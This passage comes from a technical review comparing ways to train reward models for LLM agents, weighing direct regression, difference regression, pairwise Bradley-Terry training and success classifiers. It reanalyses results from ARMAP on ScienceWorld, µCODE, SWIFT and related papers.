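The "star estimator", a more sophisticated form of direct regression analysed by Lee and colleagues, doesn't eliminate $\varepsilon$ either. It first finds the best-fitting candidate, then searches the mixtures of that candidate with each of the others. This reduces $2\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ but adds a term that grows with $R_{\max}^2$.

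### When direct regression picks the wrong attempt

Lee and colleagues construct a case where direct regression does suffer from the $2\varepsilon$ in its upper limit, because the limit alone doesn't prove that this ever happens. In the following version, rewards run from 0 to 8, and an agent can make either a careful or a quick attempt.

| | Careful attempt | Quick attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on an easy task | 7 | 6 |
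| Reward on a hard task | 1 | 0 |
| Share of attempts on easy tasks | 25% | 75% |
| Share of attempts on hard tasks | 75% | 25% |
| Average reward over all tasks | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The careful attempt is better by 1 on every task, but its average reward is lower because the agent mostly uses it on hard tasks.

Suppose neither of two candidate models takes the task into account. The first scores careful attempts 1 and quick attempts 0, which is the correct gap. The second gives them their averages, 2.5 and 4.5. The mean squared error is 18 for the first and 6.75 for the second, so direct regression selects the second, which scores the quick attempt higher on every task. With 100 training tasks, the probability of this mistake is more than 99.9%, and it rises with more data. The developer loses 1 point per task, an eighth of the maximum reward.

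In difference regression, the real gap between a careful and a quick attempt is always 1. The first candidate predicts 1 and the second predicts −2, so a single task with both kinds of attempt is enough to choose between the candidates.

This is the same problem as in the example of long and short programming attempts, except that here the difficulty may be visible and the candidates just can't use it. A third candidate that read the task could predict all four rewards exactly, and direct regression would choose that one. The failure occurs only when offsets vary between tasks, the agent behaves differently on easy and hard tasks, and the model can't represent the offsets. The first two conditions are probably common among LLM agents. The third is harder to judge, because a language model reads the whole instruction and may infer much of a task's difficulty from it. Lee and colleagues leave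 for future work whether their assumption about rewards holds in LLM applications.

Differencing doesn't fix errors that vary between attempts at the same task. If the model can't represent why one attempt is better than another, subtracting their rewards leaves that error in place. Lee and colleagues prove that, without their assumption, every learning method has a worst case in which the expected loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

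### What differencing costs

The finite-list bounds make difference regression look better in nearly every respect, apart from small numbers of attempts. The picture changes for linear models, in which the score is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the model can represent the true reward exactly, Lee and colleagues' bounds on the error are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{N} + \frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_0^2 d}{N^2} \quad\text{(direct)} \qquad\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d_C}{N} + \frac{R_{\max}^2\alpha_C^2 d_C}{N^2} \quad\text{(difference)}$$

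$d_C$ counts the independent directions in which attempts at the same task differ, so it is never larger than $d$. The quantity $\alpha_0$ measures how extreme the features of the most unusual attempt are compared with those of a typical attempt, and $\alpha_C$ measures the same thing for differences between attempts. When the model can't represent the task offsets, the direct bound gains $\varepsilon$ and several related terms, but the difference bound stays the same.

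A one-dimensional example shows how the comparison can favour direct regression. There is one kind of task and one feature, which is 1 for a common type of attempt and 2 for a rare type that makes up a share $p$ of attempts. The reward is $\theta$ times the feature, so the common attempt earns $\theta$, the rare one earns $2\theta$, and the gap between them is also $\theta$. Here

$$\alpha_0 = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+3p}}, \qquad \alpha_C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}$$

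At $p = 0.01$, these are about 2.0 and 7.1, and the second grows without limit as $p$ shrinks.

Suppose the data contain 1,000 tasks of this kind with two attempts each. Direct regression can estimate $\theta$ from all 2,000 attempts, since even the common ones carry information about it. Difference regression learns about $\theta$ only from the 20 or so tasks with one attempt of each type. In the remaining 980 or so, the two attempts differ only by noise. In a sharper bound in Lee and colleagues' appendix, the main noise term for direct regression is about a hundredth of the one for difference regression.

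That advantage depends on the rewards having no offset. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and we subtract 1 from every reward, the common attempt earns −0.5 and the rare one 0, so the rare one is still better by 0.5. But direct regression fits $\theta \approx -0.48$ and wrongly ranks the common attempt higher. Difference regression is as noisy as before, but it isn't biased. A free constant in the model would solve the problem for a single kind of task, but one constant can't match thousands of tasks with different offsets.

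Lee and colleagues also give an example where the features favour differencing, so neither method is better for every set of features. One feature describes the task and is nonzero in a share $p$ of tasks, and another describes the attempt and is +1 or −1 equally often. At $p = 0.01$, $\alpha_0$ is 7.1 because direct regression has to estimate the effect of the rare task feature. Differencing discards that feature, and $\alpha_C$ is only 1.4.

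### Tests on simulated tasks and real responses

To test this tradeoff, Lee and colleagues simulated 200 tasks with eight attempts each. The attempts came from two groups, and which group was better depended on the task. On every task, the simulated agent sampled mostly from one group, not necessarily the better one, and only occasionally from the other. They varied how often the agent sampled from the less-used group and how large the task offsets were. The linear model couldn't represent the offsets.

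The table gives the average reward lost by direct regression minus that lost by difference regression, so direct regression does better where the number is negative. The column headings give the root mean square of the offsets. For comparison, the part of the reward that depends on the attempt has a root mean square of 1.

| Share of attempts from the less-used group | No offset | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
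|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 10% | −0.001 | +0.003 | +0.016 | +0.059 | +0.198 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

Without offsets, direct regression did better in all eight simulated problems at every sampling rate above zero, but its advantage was tiny. With large offsets, it lost up to 0.25 more than difference regression. The exception is the top row, where the agent never sampled the second group, so difference regression had no comparisons between the groups to learn from. Direct regression could still infer the difference from absolute rewards on other tasks. In the bottom row, the agent used both groups equally on every task, so the offsets no longer correlated with the kind of attempt and did little harm to direct regression.

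A second simulation kept the agent's sampling fixed and changed only which property of an attempt determined its reward. When that property varied freely among attempts at the same task, both methods lost 0.0003 on average. As the reward came to depend more on a property that rarely varied, difference regression did worse than the other method. Pairwise training therefore needs attempts that differ in the property that determines success. For example, a pairwise model won't learn much about strategy from ten attempts that use the same strategy but different wording.

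Developers who don't know how large their offsets are can also combine the two losses. Lee and colleagues chose the weight of each loss by cross-validation, holding out whole tasks and measuring the difference loss on them. The combination performed nearly as well as the better of the two methods, as long as the agent sampled both groups. It did worse when one group was missing, because the held-out differences then lacked that group too.

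The test on real text used 1,000 prompts from seven datasets, including chat, mathematics, programming and summarisation. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated 1,000 responses to each prompt, and three existing reward models supplied the numerical rewards. The scorers, trained on 800 of the prompts, were linear functions of the small model's frozen internal features. For each of the other 200 prompts, each scorer picked one of the 1,000 responses, and the test measured how far that response's reward fell below the highest reward among them.

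Difference regression did significantly better for all three reward models once there were at least 64 labelled responses per prompt. With 512, it reduced the shortfall by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. The dependence on the number of responses fits the theory, but Lee and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the gain. For an agent, 64 attempts per task is a lot. Pan and colleagues' successful programming trajectories averaged 19,000 tokens, so 64 of that length would total about 1.2 million tokens. A linear scorer with one constant for all prompts may leave much more of the offset unexplained than a fully trained language model would.

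Only their smallest experiment used a Bradley-Terry type of loss. They trained reward models to guide a search through the steps of competition mathematics problems, either by regression on estimated values or on pairs built from those values. On 100 test problems, the search solved 16 with pairwise training and 15 with regression when the scorer was linear, and 13 and 10 when it was a small neural network. They ran each method with one random seed, so differences of one and three problems are weak evidence.

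### From numerical rewards to success labels

The theory covers squared errors, but reward models for agents are usually trained with one of two logarithmic losses. Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same tradeoff holds for Bradley-Terry training. It might not hold in the same form, for at least two reasons.

First, difference regression cancels a number added to the reward, while Bradley-Terry training cancels a number added to the log-odds of success. With success labels, the average reward is the probability of success. For the earlier pair of attempts with $r = 1$ and $r = 0$, the success probabilities differ by 0.07 on the hard task ($b = -3$) and by 0.23 on a medium one ($b = 0$), while the Bradley-Terry gap is 1 on both. If difficulty works this way, difference regression on success labels would still have to learn how hard each task is, because the gap in success probability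 depends on it.

Difference regression and Bradley-Terry training also use different pairs. If ten attempts at a task all fail, difference regression gets 45 pairs with a difference of zero, which push the ten scores together. Bradley-Terry training on success labels gets no pairs from that task. The advantage Bradley-Terry training gets from repeated attempts therefore depends on how many tasks have both successes and failures, which is not a factor in Lee and colleagues' bounds.

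The theory also covers only single decisions, which suits best-of-N selection. In search or reinforcement learning, the scores influence which trajectories the agent produces next, and the bounds don't cover that feedback.

### The case for classification

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their paper on Bradley-Terry models, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that developers need only "order consistency", not accurate score gaps. A reward model is order consistent if it always scores the truly better of two responses higher. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward has this property. For example, doubling or cubing all the scores changes the Bradley-Terry probabilities but not the winner of a best-of-N selection. The definition also covers pairs of responses to different prompts, so it is stricter than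 best-of-N selection requires.

A classifier with accurate probabilities meets this requirement, or nearly so. Let $p$ be the true success probability of an attempt and $\hat p$ the predicted one. If the developer keeps the attempt with the highest prediction, the loss compared with the truly best attempt is

$$p_{\text{best}} - p_{\text{kept}} = (p_{\text{best}} - \hat p_{\text{best}}) + (\hat p_{\text{best}} - \hat p_{\text{kept}}) + (\hat p_{\text{kept}} - p_{\text{kept}})$$

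The middle term can't be positive, because the kept attempt had the highest prediction. The loss is therefore at most the sum of two prediction errors. If every prediction is within 0.05 of the truth, the kept attempt is at most 0.10 less likely to succeed than the best one.

The bipartite-ranking results from the previous section rely on this to connect a classifier's training loss to its ranking errors. For cross-entropy, the root mean squared error of the predictions is at most $\sqrt{L/2}$, where $L$ is the amount by which the classifier's average loss exceeds the lowest possible one. An excess of 0.02 allows an error of up to 0.1, and halving that bound requires cutting the excess to a quarter.

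A classifier that misjudges the difficulty of many tasks has a large excess loss, which makes the guarantee weak. It may still rank attempts perfectly if it is off by the same amount on every attempt at a task, or it may rank them backwards, as direct regression did with the careful and quick attempts. The ranking theorems and Lee and colleagues' bounds are therefore compatible. The theorems give a strong guarantee only when the classifier fits the probabilities well, which includes getting the difficulty right, and differencing helps most when the model can't do that.

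Sun and colleagues propose splitting each preference pair, labeling the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training an ordinary classifier on single responses. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. If it puts the chosen response above its threshold and the rejected one below, it has also ordered the pair correctly. So the share of misordered pairs can't exceed the sum of its error rates on chosen and rejected responses. With 10% errors on each, at most 20% of pairs are in the wrong order. The bound can be very loose, because a model can order a pair correctly with both scores on the same side of the threshold, as the half-trained model did when it scored the banana chips 2 and the crisps 1.

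The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a random opponent. For a fixed pool of opponents, that probability rises with the response's quality, so a perfect classifier ranks the responses to any one prompt correctly. The classifier also has the practical advantage that it can be any standard machine-learning model, including decision trees, whereas Bradley-Terry training has to pass both responses through the same network and compare the results.

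Sun and colleagues compared the two methods across more than 12,000 training configurations, using six language models and two prompt datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with simulated errors that were more frequent when two responses were close in quality. Error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. The trained reward models were small networks or decision trees on top of fixed text embeddings. The researchers measured how much these models improved the chosen response when picking one of 500.

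The classifiers generally did better, and their performance declined less as the labels got noisier. With noise fixed at one setting, they did better at every training-set size from 5,000 to 40,000 pairs. Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Labels from reliable unit tests might be that accurate, though those from an LLM judge might not be. But each training prompt in these experiments had only two responses, so a wrong label affected one pair, whereas a mislabelled agent trajectory can affect several.

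More importantly, "chosen" and "rejected" labels differ from success and failure labels because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected response. Exactly half the responses to each prompt are therefore positive, however hard the prompt is, which removes most of the task offset before training starts. In the earlier example of long and short programming attempts, a classifier trained on success labels ranked them in the wrong order. Now suppose an annotator compares two random attempts at each issue, prefers the long one in 62% of mixed pairs and picks at random when both have the same length. Long attempts are then chosen 54% of the time and short ones 46%, so the same classifier ranks them correctly. Sun and colleagues' classifier is trained on labels that already compare responses within a task, while a classifier trained on success labels has to learn to separate attempt quality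 from task difficulty.

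## ARMAP's direct comparison of the two targets on agent tasks

The experiments described so far used simulated rewards, chat responses or mathematics. Chen and colleagues compared the two targets on an agent task in a side experiment for ARMAP. They trained one reward model on pairs of trajectories and another on the same trajectories labelled individually as successes or failures. The pairwise model did better in all 16 comparisons. However, with the strongest agent, the classifier probably did worse than picking an attempt at random, which makes it doubtful that the choice of target alone explains the gap.

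### How ARMAP builds its pairs

ARMAP produces training data without human labels or an outcome check. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight language model, does the work in four steps:

1. Given a state of the environment and a few example tasks, it proposes an instruction.
2. Acting as an agent, it tries to carry out the instruction.
3. Given the resulting trajectory, it rewrites the instruction to fit what the agent actually did. An attempt that missed its original goal becomes a success at a different task.
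4. It changes some of the actions to produce a second trajectory that doesn't fulfil the new instruction.

Each task has one successful and one failed trajectory. Chen and colleagues generated 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version of VILA on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The resulting reward models were often useful. On WebShop, best-of-N selection raised the average score of Llama-70B from 52.0 to 62.0 and that of Mistral-7B, a much weaker agent, from 17.7 to 54.4. On ScienceWorld, the small reward model also picked better attempts by Phi-3.8B, the weakest agent, than Llama-70B did when prompted to grade them (20.0 versus 16.0).

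*ScienceWorld* (2022) is a text simulation of elementary science experiments. The agent moves between rooms such as a kitchen and a greenhouse and types commands like "open", "pour" and "focus on" (which marks the object the task is about). Each task has a few required goals and 2 to 15 optional subgoals, and the score gives partial credit for them. The results below are therefore average scores out of 100, not success rates.

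### The results on ScienceWorld

To train the classifier, Chen and colleagues split each pair into two examples, labeling the good trajectory 1 and the bad one 0. They tested both reward models with four agents, using the scores for best-of-N selection from up to ten attempts and for Reflexion. In Reflexion, the agent makes one attempt at a time, and the program accepts an attempt if it scores above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent writes notes on what went wrong and tries again, up to ten times.

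| Agent | Use of the score | Classifier, seen | Pairwise, seen | Classifier, unseen | Pairwise, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Reflexion | 57.0 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| Llama-70B | Best-of-N | 47.2 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Llama-8B | Reflexion | 29.0 | 31.2 | 24.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama-8B | Best-of-N | 27.5 | 35.7 | 22.2 | 28.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Reflexion | 17.8 | 21.7 | 18.2 | 19.7 |
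| Mistral-7B | Best-of-N | 19.1 | 24.5 | 17.3 | 21.1 |
| Phi-3.8B | Reflexion | 8.6 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Phi-3.8B | Best-of-N | 17.7 | 20.0 | 13.7 | 17.0 |

The pairwise model beats the classifier by an average of 6.5 points on seen tasks and 6.7 on unseen tasks with best-of-N selection, and by about 2.3 points on both with Reflexion.

The split into seen and unseen tasks comes from *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which trained agents on ScienceWorld and tested them on 194 tasks of familiar kinds and 241 with new variations. Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on synthetic tasks instead, so we can't tell from the labels "seen" and "unseen" how closely the test tasks resembled its training data.

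Reflexion gives the reward model less influence. On ScienceWorld, if none of the ten attempts passes the threshold, the program uses the first one, so the reward model affects the result only when it rejects the first attempt and accepts a later one. Of the 16 Reflexion scores, 14 are within two points of the same agent's score from a single attempt with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

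Chen and colleagues also set the thresholds separately for different tasks and models, and they don't report the values or how they chose them. A two-point lead could easily come from a better-chosen threshold. Best-of-N selection is better evidence here because it needs no threshold.

### Worse than picking at random

Chen and colleagues' main results include greedy decoding and plain sampling as baselines without a reward model. In plain sampling, the agent makes one attempt with some randomness in its word choice. Chen and colleagues don't state whether the best-of-N candidates came from the same sampling settings. If they did, picking one at random would give the plain-sampling score on average. Each cell in this table gives the score on seen tasks, then on unseen ones.

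| Agent | Plain sampling | Greedy decoding | Best-of-N, classifier | Best-of-N, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 53.9 / 50.6 | 57.2 / 55.1 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 57.3 / 57.0 |
| Llama-8B | 24.5 / 20.6 | 29.9 / 23.8 | 27.5 / 22.2 | 35.7 / 28.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4 / 17.1 | 21.1 / 19.6 | 19.1 / 17.3 | 24.5 / 21.1 |
| Phi-3.8B | 10.0 / 7.6 | 9.5 / 6.5 | 17.7 / 13.7 | 20.0 / 17.0 |

With Llama-70B, the classifier's choices scored about 7 points below plain sampling on both seen and unseen tasks. It helped Phi-3.8B, adding 7.7 points on seen tasks and 6.1 on unseen ones. Averaged over the four agents, the classifier gained about one point over plain sampling on seen tasks and almost nothing on unseen ones, while the pairwise model gained 7.7 and 6.8 points.

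The pairwise model also improved scores only slightly with Llama-70B. On seen tasks, using it to choose from up to ten attempts gave 57.3, compared with 57.2 for a single greedy attempt. On unseen tasks, the gain over greedy decoding was 1.9 points.

Pairwise models can also fall below plain sampling. When Chen and colleagues replaced VILA with LLaVA-13B, an older and larger vision-language model, pairwise training gave 44.3 and 48.2 with Llama-70B. Across the four agents, this replacement lowered the pairwise model's scores by 7.8 points on seen tasks and 5.0 on unseen ones, roughly as much as changing the training target did. Training on a fifth of the data gave 52.1 and 50.0 with Llama-70B, and training on a twenty-fifth gave 50.6 and 47.7. The results are therefore sensitive to the base model and the amount of training data as well as the target.

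### How much of this could be noise

Chen and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs for this comparison, but the uncertainty can be estimated roughly from the number of test tasks. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error is at most 3.6 points for 194 tasks and 3.2 points for 241. For the difference between two independent sets of results, the standard error is at most about 5.1 and 4.6 points, respectively.

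A gap of two or three points in a single row is therefore weak evidence. The 13.7-point gap with Llama-70B on unseen tasks is about three times the limit, so it is unlikely to be chance. The classifier's shortfall against plain sampling averages 7.0 points over all 435 tasks, with a standard error of at most 3.4, so it is probably real. (These limits treat the tasks as independent. Many ScienceWorld tasks are variations of the same experiment, which makes the true uncertainty larger.)

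The effect of randomness in training is harder to assess. The paper seems to imply that one classifier and one pairwise model ranked the attempts of all four agents. If so, the 16 comparisons are far from independent, because one unlucky training run for the classifier would lower its score in every row.

It is less plausible that the pairwise model had a lucky run. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues generated training data with four different language models, trained a pairwise reward model on each set and used each reward model to choose among Llama-8B's attempts. The four reward models scored between 32.2 and 35.7 on seen tasks and between 24.7 and 28.1 on unseen ones, all above the classifier's 27.5 and 22.2. There are no such repeats for the classifier.

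### The "nuanced preferences" explanation

Chen and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison "captures nuanced preferences more effectively than binary classification". But both models trained on the same trajectories with the same labels, which don't record how bad a failure is. A failure that misses one detail of the instruction and a failure full of nonsense both count as the worse trajectory. As explained earlier, pairs add information only when they come from labels more detailed than success or failure, such as grades.

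A reward model scores better on this test if it can make fine distinctions. Chen and colleagues capped attempts at ten actions, while the expert trajectories that Song and colleagues collected for ScienceWorld average 14.4 turns. Many attempts probably ended unfinished, so the reward model often had to choose between two partial successes. But it couldn't have learned to do this from the labels, so any advantage of the pairwise model must come from how its loss fits the same data.

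The Llama-70B result also does not fit the explanation well. A classifier that recognised clear successes but missed finer differences should still do better than random selection, which ignores all differences. This one did worse, which suggests that it favoured some feature that correlated with lower scores.

A mismatch between the success labels and the test, which measures average score, may partly explain why the classifier fell below plain sampling. Suppose one attempt has a 30% chance of full success and otherwise scores 0.1, while another has a 5% chance and otherwise scores 0.5. A perfect success classifier picks the first, although its average score is 0.37 and the other's is 0.53. Given enough data, a pairwise model trained on success labels would make the same choice, so the mismatch doesn't explain why the pairwise model didn't also fall below plain sampling.

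The nuance explanation can be tested because ScienceWorld grades every attempt. If it is right, the pairwise model's lead in within-task accuracy should be largest for pairs of attempts with similar grades. If the classifier also misorders attempts with very different grades, such as 0.9 and 0.1, it has a more basic problem than missing nuance.

### Poor tuning

The simplest explanation is that the classifier was badly trained. Chen and colleagues list one set of training settings for ScienceWorld, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and weights taken at step 160, and don't mention tuning them separately for the classifier. The two losses have different gradients, so settings that suit one may not suit the other.

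The data-reduction experiment makes this more plausible. The pairwise model trained on a twenty-fifth of the ScienceWorld data, about 163 pairs, averaged 28.9 on seen tasks and 25.8 on unseen ones. The classifier trained on all 4,064 pairs averaged 27.9 and 24.1. If the classifier was trained properly, its loss needs more than 25 times as much data to match the pairwise loss. Nothing in the theory of the two losses predicts so large a difference for data like these.

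Splitting pairs into separate examples doesn't necessarily ruin a classifier either. In chat experiments by Sun and colleagues, Bradley-Terry training did better than classification only when the labels were very clean. ARMAP's labels may be that clean, because Llama-70B writes the failures on purpose, but Chen and colleagues don't report a label error rate.

A useful first check would be to measure the classifier's within-task accuracy on synthetic pairs held out from training. Low accuracy would mean that training failed, which a search over learning rates and stopping points might fix. If accuracy is high, training worked and the problem arose when the classifier scored real attempts.

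### Saturated scores

A well-trained classifier could still lose information in its output. If the program ranks attempts by predicted probability and stores the probabilities in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1, so any two attempts with log-odds above 6.2 would tie. Synthetic failures are often easy to recognise, so training could push many scores that high. A pairwise model would not have this problem because its scores don't pass through a sigmoid before ranking.

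But when scores tie, the choice between attempts is random. Ties could pull the classifier's result with Llama-70B towards the plain-sampling score of 53.9, but they wouldn't push it down to 47.2. This explanation is also the easiest to check, since one can rank the same attempts by log-odds and see whether the choices change.

### Artefacts of synthetic failures

In one of ARMAP's ScienceWorld training pairs, the instruction is to find a non-living thing, focus on the jug in the greenhouse and move it to a green box in the kitchen. The agent goes to the greenhouse in both trajectories. In the good one it then focuses on the jug, while in the bad one it connects a painting to the kitchen and tries to connect itself to a bathtub. The environment returns an unknown-action message, so a reward model can reject the bad trajectory without using the instruction.

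Training on such failures may teach a model to spot nonsense and error messages. This would help much more with Phi-3.8B, which presumably produces more of them, than with Llama-70B. The classifier's gains over plain sampling roughly follow this pattern. Relying on error messages could even mislead the model if a strong agent often recovers from a rejected command and succeeds. However, Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, that weaker agents benefit more because they make more bad attempts to avoid.

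Both models were trained on data with the same artefacts, so this explanation also needs a reason why the classifier did worse. One possibility is that the good and bad trajectories often share their opening steps. In pairwise training, anything those steps add equally to both scores cancels. A classifier is trained to score the same steps higher in the good trajectory and lower in the bad one. These two updates need not cancel exactly, so the classifier might memorise irrelevant details. Nobody has tested this on ARMAP's data.

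Other researchers also distrust artificial failures. *Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, lists models trained on synthetic failures among those that break down as tasks become more complex. Its example, ReWiND, is trained to predict progress through a successful recording and zero for an altered one. The paper calls ReWiND preference-based, but this is regression, so the problem can occur without a pairwise loss. *OSReward* (2026), which trains models to judge computer-use agents, collects extra failures from real attempts and filters out trivially blocked ones.

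*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) has a benchmark that would suit a test of this explanation, since it combines natural failures, failures made by fixed rules (such as dropping a constraint), and good trajectories with small edits that introduce one flaw. If artefacts are the cause, ARMAP's classifier should do well on crude alterations and much worse on natural failures, while the pairwise model should drop less. Retraining both models on real failed attempts should then shrink the gap between them. Another check is to delete the instruction from the input. A model that still separates most synthetic pairs is relying on artefacts.

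### Task offsets

Task offsets were the main theoretical reason to prefer pairwise training, but they can have little effect here because ARMAP's labels are balanced within each task, as the "chosen" and "rejected" labels were in the chat experiments.

A subtler offset is the normalising constant, which can differ between inputs. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, compared a binary loss and a ranking loss for models that learn to tell real examples from artificial ones. They prove that the ranking loss leads to the right model in the limit of infinite data even if each input has its own constant. The binary loss has this guarantee only if the model can represent the constants or if they are all the same. They also note that Mnih and Teh, who trained language models with the binary loss, set every constant to zero and found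 that this worked well.

The following example shows what this means for pairs like ARMAP's. Suppose that on task A, 90% of good trajectories and 50% of bad ones are careful, and on task B, 50% and 10% are. The rest are quick. The true log-odds of success are:

| | Careful | Quick | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.59 | −1.61 | 2.20 |
| Task B | 1.61 | −0.59 | 2.20 |

The levels differ between the tasks, but a classifier that can't distinguish the tasks still ranks attempts in the right order. Over both tasks, 70% of good trajectories and 30% of bad ones are careful, so the classifier scores careful attempts 0.85 and quick ones −0.85.

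More generally, when every task contributes one success and one failure, a property that is more common among the successes on each task is also more common among the successes overall. So a single property can't produce the reversal in the earlier example of long and short programming attempts, though a network that combines many properties could still score some combinations wrongly. Task offsets are therefore an unlikely cause of the classifier's result with Llama-70B. To see whether task offsets matter elsewhere, one could train both models on natural attempts and check whether the pairwise model's lead grows as success rates vary more between tasks.

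### Repeating the comparison

Chen and colleagues compared the two targets only on ScienceWorld. Game of 24 would be a cleaner test, because its answers are either right or wrong, so partial credit doesn't complicate the ranking. It also has nine times as many training pairs. Anyone repeating the comparison would probably have to retrain the classifier, because Heaplax's *ARMAP-RM-LoRA*, a collection of ARMAP's trained weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has one reward model for each of four environments, and none is labelled as the classifier.

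## Comparisons on other agent, code and robot tasks

ARMAP's comparison left open whether the classifier did worse because of its loss function or because it was poorly trained. Only experiments that change little besides the loss function can help settle this, and there are few of them. The two that come closest used short Python programs, where pairwise training did better, and competition mathematics, where the two losses performed about equally. Several better-known comparisons also change other things or don't include a success/failure classifier.

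### Short programs with the same labels

*Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega et al., 2025) presents µCODE, in which a language model writes a program, sees the results of public tests and tries again, for up to three turns. At each turn, a verifier picks the most promising of several programs. To compare losses for the verifier, the team sampled programs from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and ran tests to label each one correct or incorrect. They trained one verifier on these labels with binary cross-entropy and another with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of a correct and an incorrect program for the same problem.

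Jain and colleagues took their training problems from MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with 374 problems for training and 500 for testing. They also tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They plot best-of-N accuracy as N increases and report that the pairwise verifier "consistently outperforms" the classifier on both test sets.

They had expected this result and hypothesise that the Bradley-Terry loss is easier to optimise because the verifier only has to learn which programs are better, not how likely each one is to be correct.

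Task offsets may be a more specific reason. In ARMAP's data, every task had one success and one failure, so offsets could hardly matter. Here the programs are natural attempts, and some problems are much easier than others. Suppose the model writing the programs solves a third of the problems 90% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. A classifier that always predicts the overall success rate has an average loss of 0.637. If it memorises which problems are easy and predicts the success rate for each group, its loss falls to 0.241, although it still can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same problem. Such memorising is easy with only 374 training problems, but it doesn't help on new problems and doesn't reduce the pairwise loss at all. Jain and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by comparing the classifier's within-task accuracy on training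 problems and new ones.

This is the cleanest evidence for pairwise training on natural attempts. The team averaged over repeated samples of candidate programs, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty from having few test problems and a single training run. The standard error of an accuracy is at most 2.2 points on MBPP and 3.9 on HumanEval, although comparing both verifiers on the same problems reduces the noise in the difference. The paper's cross-entropy formula is also wrong. For an incorrect program with predicted probability $R$, it gives a loss of $\log R$, which has no minimum, instead of $-\log(1-R)$. This is probably a typo, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.

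A bigger limitation for agent developers is that the verifier sees only the problem and one program, not a trajectory with the earlier attempts and their test results. That is sensible for these exercises, because a program's correctness doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. But a reward model for software agents may have to find the decisive evidence in 19,000 tokens of commands and output, and this experiment didn't test whether pairwise training is still better on such inputs.

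### A near tie in mathematics

*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no such advantage. Its reward model, SWIFT, has only 180,000 to 300,000 parameters. SWIFT reads a language model's hidden states, the internal vectors the model computes while writing a solution, instead of the text. It computes a reward and a weight for each token from these vectors, and the solution's score is the weighted average of the rewards.

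The team trained SWIFT on 6,000 problems with eight solutions each and tested it on 500 others. They compared five losses on MATH, a set of competition problems. One, labeled "DPO", is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on SWIFT's scores, although the name usually refers to a method for training language models on preferences. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with best-of-N selection, with the classification result before the pairwise one.

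| Model that wrote the solutions | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.8 / 49.0 | 54.6 / 55.4 | 53.6 / 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.4 / 55.4 | 59.4 / 56.8 | 62.6 / 58.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 57.8 / 58.0 | 61.6 / 62.6 | 62.8 / 62.0 |

Classification averages 57.5 and pairwise training 57.0. Each scores higher in four of the nine cells, and they tie in the other. Without the cell for Llama-3.1-8B with 64 solutions, the averages differ by only 0.05 points. With 500 test problems, the standard error of each figure is about 2.2 points, so these results show no clear difference between the losses.

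The stopping rule may also have put the pairwise model at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out solutions after each pass through the data, stopped training when it had not improved for three passes, and kept the version with the lowest value. They report keeping all other settings constant when they changed the training loss, which suggests that they used the same rule for the pairwise model. But cross-entropy is a poor guide to a pairwise model's quality because it depends on the absolute level of the scores, which pairwise training leaves arbitrary. The rule could therefore have kept a worse version of the pairwise model.

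Even so, there are good reasons to expect a smaller pairwise advantage in SWIFT than in µCODE. SWIFT's training set has 16 times as many problems, so memorising the easy ones helps a classifier less. Hidden states may also make difficulty easier to estimate. In a preliminary experiment, a simple linear classifier used them to predict whether solutions were correct, with about 80% accuracy, and some of that signal could be the model's confidence about the problem as a whole. Finally, SWIFT uses eight solutions per problem, while in Lee and colleagues' experiments with linear scorers, learning from differences had a significant advantage only from 64 responses per prompt.

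InfoNCA, another loss in the comparison, is also relative. It uses a softmax over the scores of all the candidate solutions to a problem, so a constant added to every score cancels, as it does in a pair. InfoNCA averaged only 55.1, so cancelling the offset is not enough to make a loss work well, though the team gives results for only one setting of InfoNCA's temperature, which controls how strongly the loss favours the best candidates.

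### A verifier trained with DPO

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, report a clearer win for pairs, but they changed more than the target. V-STaR repeatedly trains a language model on its own correct solutions and uses both correct and incorrect ones to train a verifier. The verifier is trained with real DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adds no scoring layer. Its training score is

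$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{V(y \mid x)}{G(y \mid x)}$$

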